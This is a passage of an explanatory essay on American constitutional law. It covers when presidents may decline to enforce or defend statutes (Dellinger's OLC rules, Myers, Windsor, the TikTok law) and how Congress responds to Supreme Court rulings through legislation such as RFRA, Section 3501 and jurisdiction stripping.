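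The duty to defend statutes in court is a more recent idea. The law professors Clarke and Epps (2025) cite research that found the phrase "duty to defend" in Justice Department opinions only from 1980 onward, whereas presidents since Jefferson had claimed a right not to enforce statutes. They think the duties to enforce and to defend work better as presumptions, so that the executive would presume a statute is valid and defend it except in extreme cases.

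### Dellinger's tests

Walter Dellinger tried to specify when it gives way. In 1994 he headed the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions executive agencies treat as binding. His advice to the White House, in the Department of Justice's *Presidential Authority to Decline to Execute Unconstitutional Statutes* (1994), amounts to six rules:

1. Warn Congress about a constitutional problem while it is still considering the bill.
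2. Presume that an enacted statute is valid, defer heavily to Congress's judgment, and where possible read the wording in a way that avoids the problem.
3. If the Supreme Court would uphold a provision, generally execute it, even if the president thinks it unconstitutional.
4. If the president thinks it unconstitutional and the Court would probably agree, he may decline to execute it. He should first weigh the effect on people's rights and on his own office, and whether complying or refusing is more likely to let a court decide.
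5. If the provision limits the president's own constitutional powers, he may decline unless he is convinced that the Court would disagree with him.
6. If a court is unlikely ever to rule on such a limit, he may act on his own understanding of the Constitution.

Dellinger added that a president keeps these options after signing the bill, so he need not veto a whole defence budget to avoid carrying out one unconstitutional clause in it.

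The third rule is hardly departmentalist. Most supremacists ask officials to follow the Court's past decisions, but Dellinger asks the president to follow the decision he expects the Court to make. If the president expects the justices to uphold the leaflet law by five votes to four, he should fine Ruiz, even though no court has ruled and he believes she is right. His own judgment still matters, because he may ignore the law only if he believes it is unconstitutional and expects the Court to agree.

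The fifth rule reverses the presumption. If the president thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the Court would agree with him, he must enforce the leaflet law. But he may disregard a law that limits his power to dismiss officials, because he isn't convinced that he would lose. The sixth rule requires no prediction. Dellinger meant it mainly for limits on the president as commander in chief, which seldom reach a court.

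Dellinger therefore comes close to judicial supremacy on citizens' rights and to departmentalism on the president's own powers. His reason for the difference was that if presidents always obeyed laws that restricted them, there might never be a lawsuit in which the Court could review the restriction. That argument justifies the fifth rule, under which a refusal can start a lawsuit, but not the sixth, which gives a president the most freedom where he is judging his own powers and no court is likely to correct him.

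Johnsen, who worked in OLC when Dellinger wrote the opinion, would add a safeguard by asking presidents for more care and candour where courts are unlikely to intervene. In her theory of *functional departmentalism*, a president's freedom to act on his own reading of the Constitution depends on the power he is using, the provision in question, the effect on people's rights and how carefully he reached his view. Barron (2000) notes that the legal scholar Christopher May denies that presidents have a power of non-enforcement, but would put limits like Dellinger's on it if they did.

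### Woodrow Wilson dismisses a postmaster

Dellinger's main precedent is *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute let the president remove certain postmasters only with the Senate's consent. In 1920 Woodrow Wilson removed Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate. Myers sued for the rest of his salary, and his estate continued the case after he died. The government's lawyers argued that the statute was unconstitutional, so the Court invited a senator, George Wharton Pepper, to defend it. The justices held, six to three, that Congress could not restrict the president's removal power in this way.

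Dellinger stressed that no precedent had settled the question in 1920, and that none of the nine justices criticised Wilson for acting before a court had ruled. Their silence is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Myers was suing for his pay, which depended on whether the dismissal was valid, not on whether Wilson should have waited. Civiletti drew a better argument from the same case, that an unconstitutional statute is void from the start, so nobody has to obey it while waiting for a court to rule. But this protects a president only if the courts later agree with him. If two justices in the majority had voted the other way, Wilson would have broken a valid law, and the government would have owed Myers his salary.

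Wilson could not have relied on enforcement discretion, because he had himself done what the statute forbade rather than overlooked someone else's violation. Only a constitutional objection could justify his action. The case reached a court because the statute gave Myers a salaried job, and losing that job was an injury he could sue over.

### The Defense of Marriage Act: enforced but not defended

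Barack Obama continued to enforce the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, but stopped defending it in court. Edith Windsor had married Thea Spyer in Canada in 2007. When Spyer died two years later, the federal government charged Windsor $363,053 in estate tax that she would not have owed if her spouse had been a man, and she sued for a refund.

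On 23 February 2011 Attorney General Eric Holder told Congress that he and President Obama considered Section 3 of the Defense of Marriage Act unconstitutional. The Justice Department would stop defending the section, but agencies would keep enforcing it until Congress repealed it or the courts ruled definitively. Holder said this approach recognised the judiciary as "the final arbiter" of the dispute. A committee of House leaders hired lawyers to defend the section instead.

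Windsor won in the lower courts, and the government appealed even though it agreed with her. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that the dispute was still live because the government had not paid her. The House's lawyers defended the provision, and the Court struck it down by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the Court had no power to decide a case in which both sides wanted the same ruling.

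The Court had allowed something similar in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had given each of its houses a *legislative veto*, the power to cancel an executive decision by its own vote, and the House used it to reverse a decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The immigration service agreed with Chadha that the veto was unconstitutional, so Congress defended the statute instead. The service would still have deported him, however, so the courts had a real dispute to decide.

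At the argument in *Windsor*, Chief Justice Roberts asked why Obama did not have "the courage of his convictions" and stop enforcing the law, a question a departmentalist could also ask. Obama kept enforcing a law he thought void, which harmed couples for more than two years. But if he had refunded Windsor's money, she would have had no case to bring to the Supreme Court, and a later president could have started taxing widows like her again. Discretion was not an alternative either, because it lets a prosecutor drop a charge but does not authorize a tax official to pay a refund that the statute denies.

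Not defending a law can also prevent a full appeal. On the day it decided *Windsor*, the Court dismissed an appeal over California's ban on same-sex marriage. State officials had enforced the ban but refused to defend it, and they did not appeal when a trial judge held it unconstitutional. The ban's private sponsors appealed, but the Court held that they had suffered no injury of their own. The trial judge's order therefore stood, and the Court never ruled on the ban.

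### Notices to Congress since 2025

According to PolicyRisk's *§530D Report on Enforcement of Laws*, the attorney general must notify Congress when the Justice Department declines to enforce a law, defend it, or appeal a ruling against it because officials think the law is unconstitutional. Some large or long-lasting settlements also require notice.

The Department of Justice's public log lists 27 notices from 5 February 2025 to 9 June 2026, the same number as in Joe Biden's entire four-year term, so the monthly rate has about tripled. The log does not separate refusals to defend from decisions not to appeal or from settlements, and many entries give only the name of a case. Probably fewer than 27 of the notices are outright refusals to defend.

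Of the notices whose titles describe a law, six concern limits on dismissing officials and seven concern preferences or classifications based on race or sex. The notices about race or sex fit Dellinger's fourth rule reasonably well, since the Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions made further rulings of that kind likely. The notices about dismissals depend on his fifth rule. The Court had upheld protections against dismissal for members of the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, but the department announced in February 2025 that it would stop defending such protections and ask the Court to overrule that decision. Trump began dismissing protected officials before the Court had ruled on that request, and they, like Myers, could sue over their lost jobs.

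The log does not record how vigorously the department defends a law. Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla, Welch Condemn DOJ’s Failure to Vigorously Defend Fundamental Gun Violence Prevention* (2026) reports that thirteen senators complained in September 2026 that the department would not seek immediate relief on appeal after a district judge struck down important requirements of a 1934 firearms law.

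### Signing a bill while rejecting part of it

Presidents more often object to one clause than to a whole statute. They usually do so in a *signing statement*, an official pronouncement issued when the president signs a bill (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Signing Statements*, 2012). Franklin Roosevelt made these statements routine. In 2006, newspapers reported that George W. Bush had used them to challenge hundreds of laws, and an American Bar Association task force opposed using them to declare that a president would disregard part of a law. Obama continued to issue them for what he called well-founded constitutional objections.

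*The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, by Clarke and Epps, describes what presidents do after objecting to a statute. Clarke and Epps studied public records such as OLC opinions, signing statements, letters to Congress and agency regulations, and searched an archive of presidential papers by keyword. They concentrated on decisions that the president and the Justice Department made when they were not preparing for an imminent lawsuit, because lawyers in court say what they think judges will accept. Clarke worked in OLC from 2017 to 2023.

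Clarke and Epps found that presidents often announce a *treatment* of an unconstitutional clause, meaning that they refuse to follow it as written but do something lawful that serves its purpose. In December 1963 Lyndon Johnson signed a bill that barred the Panama Canal Company from disposing of property without the approval of congressional committees. He called the clause unconstitutional, but said he would treat it as a request for information and keep the committees informed. Clarke and Epps date the modern practice from this statement, although the list of examples attached to Dellinger's opinion shows John F. Kennedy using almost the same words in January 1963.

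By one count, more than a hundred signing statements have announced treatments since 1964. The figure is rough because it comes from a search for the word "treat", and Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan seem to have done the same thing in other words. Most treatments concern the division of power between Congress and the president, not the rights of the public, and few have anything to do with enforcement discretion. A president who declines to ask a committee's permission, for example, does so because he denies that he needs it, not because he lacks the staff to ask.

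*Chadha* should have ended many of these disputes, but Congress still passes clauses that require committee approval, and presidents have cited the decision against such clauses at least 49 times since 1993. Even so, the executive often obeys them. Defense Department rules still require committee approval before the department moves some money between programmes, and a congressional watchdog has warned agencies that ignoring such requirements could strain relations with Congress. A committee that is ignored can cut the agency's budget the next year.

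A judicial supremacist ought to find this as troubling as open defiance, since both branches are acting as if the Court had not ruled. Clarke and Epps point out that the Court has often said a branch's consent does not make an unlawful transfer of power valid. But when Congress and the executive both consent, nobody may be left to challenge the transfer in court.

The study also found that the executive has never settled on one method of interpretation. Meese committed the Justice Department to original meaning in 1985, yet OLC opinions under later Republican presidents relied heavily on precedent and practice. OLC says it answers only concrete questions, but it has sent every agency's chief lawyer broad surveys of constitutional law. Clarke and Epps still consider the system a real and partly successful attempt to keep the executive within the law, but they caution that the second Trump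 administration appears to have bypassed the normal reviews. Much of OLC's advice is confidential, so no one can tell from public records how often it told a president he had to obey a law he disliked.

### The TikTok law

The dispute over TikTok, a video app, tested what happens when a president declines to enforce a law that the Supreme Court has just upheld. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business by 19 January 2025. After that date, companies such as Apple and Google could not distribute or update the app unless ByteDance had done so. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user. With about 170 million American users, the theoretical maximum was enormous:

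$5,000 × 170,000,000 = $850 billion

TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but the Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January. Three days later, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause repeatedly, until a joint venture with new investors took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. The statute allowed one delay of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Trump made no such certification when he first ordered the pause.

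The judgment rejected TikTok's claim but did not require the government to enforce anything, so Trump did not defy it. He also did not dispute the Court's reading of the First Amendment. In his order, Trump cited his responsibility for national security and foreign policy and his wish to negotiate a solution. Attorney General Pam Bondi later wrote to the companies that the law, properly read, did not intrude on the president's core powers in those areas, an argument the Court had not considered.

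Under Dellinger's fifth rule, a sincere claim about presidential power might excuse a refusal to enforce a statute. The administration's claim was weak because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress had specified how much delay the president could allow. The administration also stopped short of calling the law unconstitutional, and the Department of Justice's log lists no notice about it.

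Enforcement discretion better explains part of what Trump did, since the government does not have to sue every company that breaks a law. But he also ordered the attorney general to assure the companies that they had not broken the law during the pause and owed nothing for that period. Bondi's letters gave up the government's claims against them. An official with that discretion may leave a violation unpunished, but may not declare in advance that it is legal. That promise comes much closer to the dispensing power Webster feared than anything in Jackson's veto message did.

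### When nobody can sue

A company fined under the TikTok law could have challenged the fine in court, but the decision not to fine anyone is much harder to challenge because few people could show that it injured them in particular. The law was meant to protect Americans from foreign surveillance and manipulation, a risk spread over millions of people.

The Supreme Court has made it difficult to sue officials for not enforcing a law. In 1973 it held that a mother could not challenge a prosecutor's refusal to charge her child's father with failing to pay support, because a citizen has no legal interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) it presumed that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. In *United States v. Texas* (2023) it held that two states could not challenge a policy of arresting fewer immigrants, even though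 the states said the policy cost them money. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue either, because the whole legislature shares their loss.

These rules make sense for ordinary discretion, since judges are badly placed to decide how many rangers should patrol a park. But they also protect a president who objects to a law on constitutional grounds. In *Chaney* and *Texas*, the justices left open whether a court could act if the executive abandoned its statutory duties altogether.

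Whether a court can review non-enforcement depends more on what the statute gives particular people than on the president's reasons. Myers lost a salary, and Marshall's wounded veteran would lose a pension. If a president stops enforcing the leaflet law, the only likely objector is a park visitor bothered by litter, and she has no right to have Ruiz fined. In some cases, Congress could let people who suffer a concrete loss sue the violator themselves. But a phone user who fears that a foreign government might someday read her data would probably still have no case.

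## Passing a statute that contradicts the Supreme Court

Congress disagrees with the Supreme Court mainly by passing laws. The effect of such a law depends on whether the Court was interpreting a statute or the Constitution.

Congress can rewrite a statute if it thinks the Court has misread it. In 2007 the Court held that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a tyre factory, had waited too long to complain that her employer paid her less than men. Congress changed the time limit in 2009. Even a strict judicial supremacist has no objection to this, because Congress decides what its own statutes require.

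A constitutional ruling is much harder to reverse. Under Article V, two-thirds of each house can propose an amendment, which takes effect if three-quarters of the states ratify it. Americans have overturned at least four decisions this way:

| Decision | What the Court held | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793) | A citizen of one state could sue another state in federal court | Eleventh (1795) |
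| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Black Americans could not be citizens | Fourteenth (1868) |
| *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895) | Congress could not tax income from property without dividing the tax among the states by population | Sixteenth (1913) |
| *Oregon v. Mitchell* (1970) | Congress could not lower the voting age to 18 in state and local elections | Twenty-sixth (1971) |

The states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment in about 100 days, partly because it spared election officials from keeping separate lists of voters for federal and state elections. *Mitchell* had let 18-year-olds vote for president but not for governor. Few amendments offer the states such a practical benefit, and a minority of states can block one, so members of Congress who dislike a constitutional ruling often try to pass an ordinary statute instead.

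Congress can repeal the leaflet law without contradicting the Court, even if the Court has upheld it. But if the Court rules for Ana Ruiz and Congress passes the same ban again, judges must choose between the new statute and their own precedent. Congress did nearly this in 1989, when it made burning the American flag a crime about four months after the Court had ruled against a similar Texas law. Congress worded its ban more neutrally than Texas had, but the same five-justice majority held it unconstitutional the next year.

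### Peyote and the Religious Freedom Restoration Act

Oregon refused unemployment benefits to two men who had lost their jobs for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in ceremonies of the Native American Church. State law banned peyote for everyone. Under *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), a state that substantially burdened someone's religious practice had to show a compelling reason. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices that the First Amendment does not excuse believers from obeying a neutral law that applies to everybody. Otherwise, he feared, people could claim religious exemptions from almost any civic duty, and judges would have to decide which practices were central to a faith. The other four justices wanted to keep the older test, although one thought Oregon had met it.

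Congress sided with the four justices who had objected to the rule in *Smith*. It passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 by a voice vote in the House and by 97 votes to 3 in the Senate. The Act barred every level of government from substantially burdening a person's religious exercise, unless the burden was the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling government interest. It covered all federal and state law, past and future. Congress named *Smith* in the text and declared that it was restoring the test from *Sherbert*.

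### A church too small for its parish

St. Peter Catholic Church in Boerne, Texas, seated about 230 people, and 40 to 60 parishioners could not fit into some Sunday masses. The archbishop of San Antonio allowed the parish to enlarge the building. A few months later, the city council created a commission to protect historic districts. The city refused a building permit because it considered the church part of a historic district, and the archbishop sued under the 1993 Act.

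In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), six justices of the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to impose the Act on the states. Walter Dellinger, by then acting solicitor general, had defended the Act for the government. Congress had relied on Section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which gives it power "to enforce, by appropriate legislation" the rights that the Amendment protects against the states, including the free exercise of religion. But Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that Congress "does not enforce a constitutional right by changing what the right is".

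Kennedy accepted that Congress may sometimes ban conduct that the Constitution allows to prevent conduct that it forbids. In 1959 the Court had held that a state could require voters to pass a literacy test, but it later let Congress suspend such tests because officials had used them to keep Black citizens from voting. To distinguish laws that prevent constitutional violations from laws that redefine the right, Kennedy required "congruence and proportionality" between the constitutional injury and the means Congress uses against it.

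He then compared the 1993 Act with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Congress had extensive evidence of racial discrimination in voting, and it aimed the toughest parts of the 1965 law at the regions with the worst records. The hearings on religious freedom produced no example from the previous 40 years of a general law motivated by religious bigotry. Witnesses instead described laws that burdened believers by accident, such as rules requiring autopsies that violated the beliefs of Jewish and Hmong families. Yet the 1993 Act applied to every law of every government and had no end date. It was also stricter than the case law Congress said it was restoring, because it required governments to use the least restrictive means.

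Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented mainly because she thought *Smith* was wrong and wanted the Court to correct it. She accepted most of what Kennedy wrote about Congress's power.

Kennedy admitted that the line between enforcing and redefining a right is "not easy to discern", and later cases show this. The Court used his test to stop state employees from suing their employers for damages over age discrimination (2000) and disability discrimination (2001), but in 2003 it let them sue over family leave. Johnsen calls these cases a new judicial supremacy, because the Court treats Congress's attempts to define rights as an intrusion on judicial power.

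### What survived

The Act still binds the federal government. Congress needs Section 5 to control the states, but it can limit federal laws and agencies under the powers it used to create them. Applying the Act to the federal government also doesn't contradict *Smith*, because the Court held there that the Constitution does not require religious exemptions, not that it forbids them. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in *Boerne* that the whole Act unconstitutionally favoured religion over unbelief, but no other justice joined him.

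In 2006 the justices unanimously relied on the Act to protect a small church that used a hallucinogenic tea as a sacrament, as PolicyRisk notes. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), they ruled five to four that some family-owned companies could refuse to provide insurance for certain contraceptives. A federal statute therefore gives religious objectors much of the protection that the Court said the First Amendment does not.

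In 2000 Congress also passed a narrower law that applies to the states. It protects prisoners' religious practice and religious uses of land, including church buildings, and is based partly on Congress's powers over federal spending and interstate commerce. The same law removed the states from the 1993 Act's definition of "government", bringing the text into line with *Boerne*.

### Congress's claim to interpret the Fourteenth Amendment

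Section 5 gives Congress, not the courts, the power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment. Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that the drafters of the amendments passed after the Civil War included such powers because they did not trust the Supreme Court to protect Black Americans' political rights. They had good reason, since the Court had decided *Dred Scott* only nine years before Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment.

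Departmentalists' best precedent is the Supreme Court's *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966). New York required voters to be literate in English, which kept many of New York City's several hundred thousand Puerto Rican migrants from voting. In the Voting Rights Act, Congress protected the vote of anyone who had completed sixth grade in a Puerto Rican school that taught in a language other than English. New York argued that Congress could override a state law only if judges would also find that law unconstitutional. Justice William Brennan, who had written most of *Cooper v. Aaron*, answered for seven justices that this rule would leave Congress with the "insignificant role" of abolishing laws that judges were already prepared to reject.

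Brennan upheld the provision on two grounds. The first was that the vote would help Puerto Ricans press for equal treatment in schools, housing and policing. The second was that Congress could have concluded that the English requirement was itself unconstitutional discrimination. On either ground, it was enough that the Court could "perceive a basis" for Congress's judgment. The second ground helps departmentalists more, because under it Congress could act on its own view of equal protection whether or not the justices shared it.

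Justice John Marshall Harlan replied in dissent that courts must ultimately decide whether a state has violated the Constitution. He asked why Congress, if it could use its discretion to expand rights, could not also use it to weaken them. Brennan answered in a footnote, reproduced by FindLaw, that Section 5 gives Congress no power to "restrict, abrogate, or dilute" the Amendment's guarantees. Under his rule, Congress could not use Section 5 to deny citizenship to the children of temporary visitors, whom the Court held to be citizens in *Trump v. Barbara*. But someone must still decide what counts as dilution, and if the Court does, it is again defining the right.

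Kennedy conceded in *Boerne* that parts of *Morgan* could support a power to expand rights, but he thought this was not the best reading. He said both of Brennan's grounds rested on unconstitutional discrimination by New York. This is strained, because Brennan had expressly declined to decide whether New York's law was unconstitutional. Kennedy had better support in *Oregon v. Mitchell*, where four of the five justices who rejected the lower voting age for state elections also denied that Congress could settle the Constitution's meaning.

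Kennedy and Brennan also drew opposite conclusions from the drafting of the Amendment. In February 1866 Representative John Bingham proposed letting Congress pass all laws "necessary and proper" to secure equal protection. The House shelved the proposal after three days of complaints that it gave Congress too much power over the states. Kennedy inferred that the drafters deliberately gave Congress less power in the final wording. Brennan maintained that nobody had thought the change to "appropriate legislation" reduced Congress's power, and cited Bingham. The complaints show that many members did not want Congress to replace state law wholesale, but they are weaker evidence that members wanted judges alone to say what equal protection means.

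Kennedy's most persuasive argument is that if Congress could redefine rights freely, a simple majority could change the Constitution without using Article V. This is an argument against unlimited congressional power, but it does not explain why the Court should give so little weight to a reading of the First Amendment that four justices and nearly the whole Senate had shared.

### When better fact-finding helps

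Congress can hold hearings, commission studies and draw on its members' experience of politics. In *Morgan*, Brennan cited a Louisiana congressman who had concluded from thirty years in politics that French-speaking voters who could not read English generally understood the issues as well as anyone. New York City had Spanish-language newspapers and radio stations that covered elections. Harlan agreed that courts should respect Congress's findings of fact, but he objected that Congress had made none here. The provision was introduced on the Senate floor, without a committee hearing or report.

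Congress held many hearings before passing the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, but facts could not settle its main disagreement with the Court, which was about what the First Amendment requires. Even if hearings established how often zoning rules burden churches, Congress and the Court could still disagree about whether the amendment entitles a church to an exemption.

Abu El-Haj argues in *Linking the Questions* that the Court deserves the last word by default because it is generally the most competent interpreter, but that its claim weakens when a decision depends on methods in which judges have no special expertise. Even then, she would let other branches share in interpreting the Constitution only if the Court had failed to resolve the question over a series of cases and the benefits outweighed the loss of certainty. Her example is the use of race in drawing electoral districts. Her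 test would give Congress more room than *Boerne* does, but it would not easily have justified the 1993 Act, because Congress passed it only three years after *Smith*.

### The statute meant to displace *Miranda*

Congress tried to add protection with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, but in 1968 it had tried to reduce the protection that *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) gave suspects. *Miranda* requires police to give four warnings before questioning a suspect in custody: that he may stay silent, that prosecutors can use what he says against him, that he may have a lawyer present, and that the court will appoint one if he cannot afford one. If the police don't warn him, prosecutors generally cannot use his answers to prove his guilt. Before *Miranda*, judges asked whether a confession was voluntary in all the circumstances. The 1968 law, Section 3501 of the federal criminal code, required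 federal judges to return to that question and to treat warnings as only one factor.

Ramsey Clark, the attorney general in 1968, told prosecutors to keep following *Miranda*, and later administrations rarely relied on the statute. The statute's first real test in the Supreme Court came 32 years after Congress passed it, in the case of Charles Dickerson, who was accused of bank robbery. He had made a statement at an FBI office without receiving the warnings, and the trial judge excluded it. The Fourth Circuit applied section 3501 even though the prosecutors had not relied on it, and held that Congress could override *Miranda*.

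By the time *Dickerson v. United States* (2000) reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with Dickerson that the statute was invalid, so the justices invited the law professor Paul Cassell to defend it. Former attorneys general Benjamin Civiletti and Edwin Meese also filed briefs, with Civiletti supporting Dickerson and Meese supporting the statute.

The Court ruled for Dickerson by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress may change rules of evidence that the Court creates for federal trials, but "may not legislatively supersede" its constitutional decisions. He considered *Miranda* a constitutional decision because the Court had always applied it to state trials, and the Court can impose rules on state courts only to enforce the Constitution. The Court also declined to overrule *Miranda*, noting that the warnings had become part of routine police practice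 and the national culture.

### A constitutional rule that the Constitution may not require

Earlier opinions, including one Rehnquist himself wrote in 1974, had described the warnings as "not themselves rights protected by the Constitution". The Court had also made exceptions to the warning requirement. In one case, police caught a rape suspect in a grocery store and asked where his gun was before warning him. The Court let prosecutors use his answer, although the Fifth Amendment absolutely forbids them to use a compelled answer. *Miranda, the Constitution, and Congress* asks why the Court denied that the Constitution requires the warnings, if it does, and why Congress can't dispense with them, if it doesn't.

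Scalia pressed the same point in dissent. He argued that a court may disregard a statute only if the statute violates the Constitution, and that the majority never declared that using a voluntary but unwarned confession violates the Constitution. He thought the majority could not declare this because too few justices believed it. Cassell (2001) complained that the majority had neither accepted nor denied this charge.

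Rehnquist's opinion begins to answer this by noting that *Miranda* had allowed Congress and the states to replace the warnings with anything at least as effective in informing suspects of their right to silence and protecting it. On this view, the Constitution requires some reliable safeguard against compelled confessions, and the warnings serve as that safeguard until Congress or a state replaces them. Section 3501 failed because it restored the test that the Court had found inadequate in *Miranda*.

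That explains how a rule can be constitutional even though the Constitution does not demand those exact warnings, but it does not fully answer Scalia's comparison with *Boerne*. Both *Miranda* and the Religious Freedom Restoration Act prevent violations by forbidding some conduct that the Constitution allows. The Court requires Congress to show that such a rule is congruent and proportional, even though Section 5 expressly gives Congress a power to enforce rights. The Court had set no similar limit on itself, and no clause expressly gives it that power. Defenders can say that judges need workable rules for deciding what evidence to admit, and that *Miranda* covers far less than the Act did. Those are good reasons for the warnings, but they do not explain why Congress should have less freedom than the Court to take precautions.

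The Court added to the puzzle in 2022. It held in *Vega v. Tekoh* that failing to give *Miranda* warnings does not itself violate the Fifth Amendment, so a suspect cannot sue an officer for damages on that basis, but it left *Dickerson* in place.

### Whether Congress must agree, or only expect to lose

In his *Boerne* opinion, Kennedy surprisingly agreed with departmentalists that Congress has "not just the right but the duty" to judge the Constitution's meaning for itself when it acts within its powers, and he quoted James Madison telling the House the same thing in 1789. He then gave a warning that is only a prediction about what judges will do. If Congress legislates against an existing precedent, he wrote, the Court will follow the precedent in later cases, and "contrary expectations must be disappointed".

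Rehnquist's statement that Congress "may not" supersede a constitutional decision had the same practical effect, although it sounds more like a command. Judges refused to apply the statute, but no court ordered Congress to repeal section 3501, and it remains in the federal code. In dissent, Scalia announced that he would not follow the Court's precedent and would keep applying the statute until Congress repealed it.

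If these rulings are only predictions, they can turn out to be wrong. In 2000 the Court held Nebraska's ban on a method of late abortion unconstitutional, partly because it had no exception for the woman's health. In 2003 Congress passed a similar ban, also without a health exception, and declared that the method was never medically necessary. The Court upheld the federal law five to four in 2007. Congress had defined the method more precisely, but the justices found some of its factual claims mistaken. Samuel Alito had also replaced Sandra Day O'Connor, which probably mattered more than the new evidence. The new ban still gave the Court a chance to reconsider.

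This gives members of Congress a good reason to vote on their own reading of the Constitution, but not to ignore who will be harmed if the courts disagree. An exemption for churches mainly takes up governments' time and money, although it can also burden other people, such as employees who lose insurance cover. A new ban on leaflets would expose Ben Cole to fines before any judge could rule on it. Congress could reduce that harm by having the ban take effect only after the courts had decided a test case.

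The Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026 has renewed Congress's interest in responding by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the Court made it much harder to challenge electoral maps under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act for weakening minority votes. The Court also held that Louisiana violated the Constitution by drawing a second majority-minority district to comply with Section 2. Congress can rewrite Section 2, but new wording would not protect a state from the constitutional objection to drawing districts by race.

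News From The States' *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem speaker-to-be's to-do list* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has promised to pass a bill restoring the Act's protections. His party will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, so the bill may never reach the courts.

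## Changing the courts' jurisdiction or membership

Congress can also weaken the courts without contradicting them. It can take cases away from judges, change the number of seats, limit the orders judges may issue, cut the courts' budgets or impeach judges. A member of Congress can accept that the Supreme Court's opinions bind everyone and still vote to let the Court hear fewer cases. Judicial supremacy therefore doesn't rule out any of these measures, even though their supporters usually want to change what the courts decide.

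### What Congress can take away

*Jurisdiction stripping* means passing a statute that stops some or all federal courts from hearing a certain kind of case. Congress has the most freedom with the lower courts, because Article III does not require it to create any. Congress has never given them every case they could constitutionally hear. For example, a suit under state law between citizens of different states can go to federal court only if more than $75,000 is at stake.

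Congress cannot reduce the Supreme Court's original jurisdiction, which Article III defines. But nearly all of the Court's cases come to it on appeal, and Article III grants appellate jurisdiction "with such Exceptions, and under such Regulations as the Congress shall make". This Exceptions Clause does not limit how large an exception can be. *Congressional Control over the Supreme Court* (Lampe 2023) suggests that Article III's requirement of "one supreme Court" may set a limit, because a court that could not review other courts' decisions would hardly be supreme. The law professor Akhil Amar argues that some federal court must be able to hear every constitutional case. Henry Hart, an earlier scholar, thought that state courts could protect constitutional rights if Congress closed the federal ones.

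The Supreme Court has never had to choose between these theories. In *Ex parte McCardle* (1869), it accepted a narrow exception that Congress had made to its appellate jurisdiction. The army had arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for articles attacking the military government of the defeated South. He appealed to the Supreme Court under an 1867 habeas corpus statute. After the justices heard arguments, Congress repealed the provision that allowed his appeal because its members feared a ruling against their policy for the South. The Court dismissed the case, saying it was "not at liberty to inquire into the motives of the legislature". But it pointed out that prisoners could still bring cases to it under an older statute, and later that year it accepted another Mississippi prisoner's case under that statute.

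*United States v. Klein* (1872) limited Congress's power over the courts' jurisdiction. During the Civil War the government seized and sold southern cotton, and a statute let owners who had stayed loyal claim the proceeds. One owner had received a presidential pardon. The Court had treated such a pardon as equivalent to loyalty in an earlier case, and the owner's estate won $125,300. While the government was appealing, Congress ordered judges to treat such a pardon as proof of disloyalty and then dismiss the claim for lack of jurisdiction. The Court refused to comply because Congress had told judges how to decide a pending case and had changed the effect of a pardon, which was the president's to grant.

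Congress barred every court from hearing habeas corpus petitions by foreigners whom the government held as enemy combatants at Guantánamo Bay. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the prisoners had a constitutional right to habeas corpus, which the ban violated. Congress had not formally suspended that right, and the limited review it offered instead gave prisoners too little opportunity to present new evidence.

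*Patchak v. Zinke* (2018) made the limit from *Klein* less certain. David Patchak sued over the government's decision to take land in Michigan into trust for an Indian tribe. After the Supreme Court let his suit proceed, Congress ordered that any suit about the land "shall be promptly dismissed". Patchak lost six to three, but no opinion had a majority. Four justices thought Congress had changed the law by removing jurisdiction, which it may do even while a case is pending. Two relied on the government's immunity from suit. The three dissenters thought Congress had decided who would win the case.

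| What Congress might do | Where the law stands | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the lower courts' jurisdiction | Generally allowed | Congress need not create those courts |
| Close one route to the Supreme Court and leave another open | Allowed | *McCardle* |
| Reduce the Supreme Court's original jurisdiction | Forbidden | Article III defines it |
| Tell judges how to decide a pending case without changing the law | Forbidden | *Klein* |
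| Reopen a court's final judgment | Forbidden | *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) |
| End habeas corpus without suspending it or providing an adequate substitute | Forbidden | *Boumediene* |
| End a single lawsuit by removing jurisdiction | Unsettled | *Patchak* produced no majority opinion |
| Bar Supreme Court appeals on a whole constitutional subject | Unsettled | The Court has never ruled on so broad an exception |
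| Close every court, state and federal, to a constitutional claim | Unsettled, probably forbidden | The Court reads statutes to avoid this result |

### Why stripping can backfire

Suppose the Supreme Court rules for Ana Ruiz, and Congress responds by barring the Court from hearing any more cases about leaflets. Lower courts must still apply the precedent when Ben Cole challenges a fine, and the only court that could overrule it can no longer hear such cases. Members of Congress who thought the decision was wrong would have made it permanent, at least in courts that follow it faithfully.

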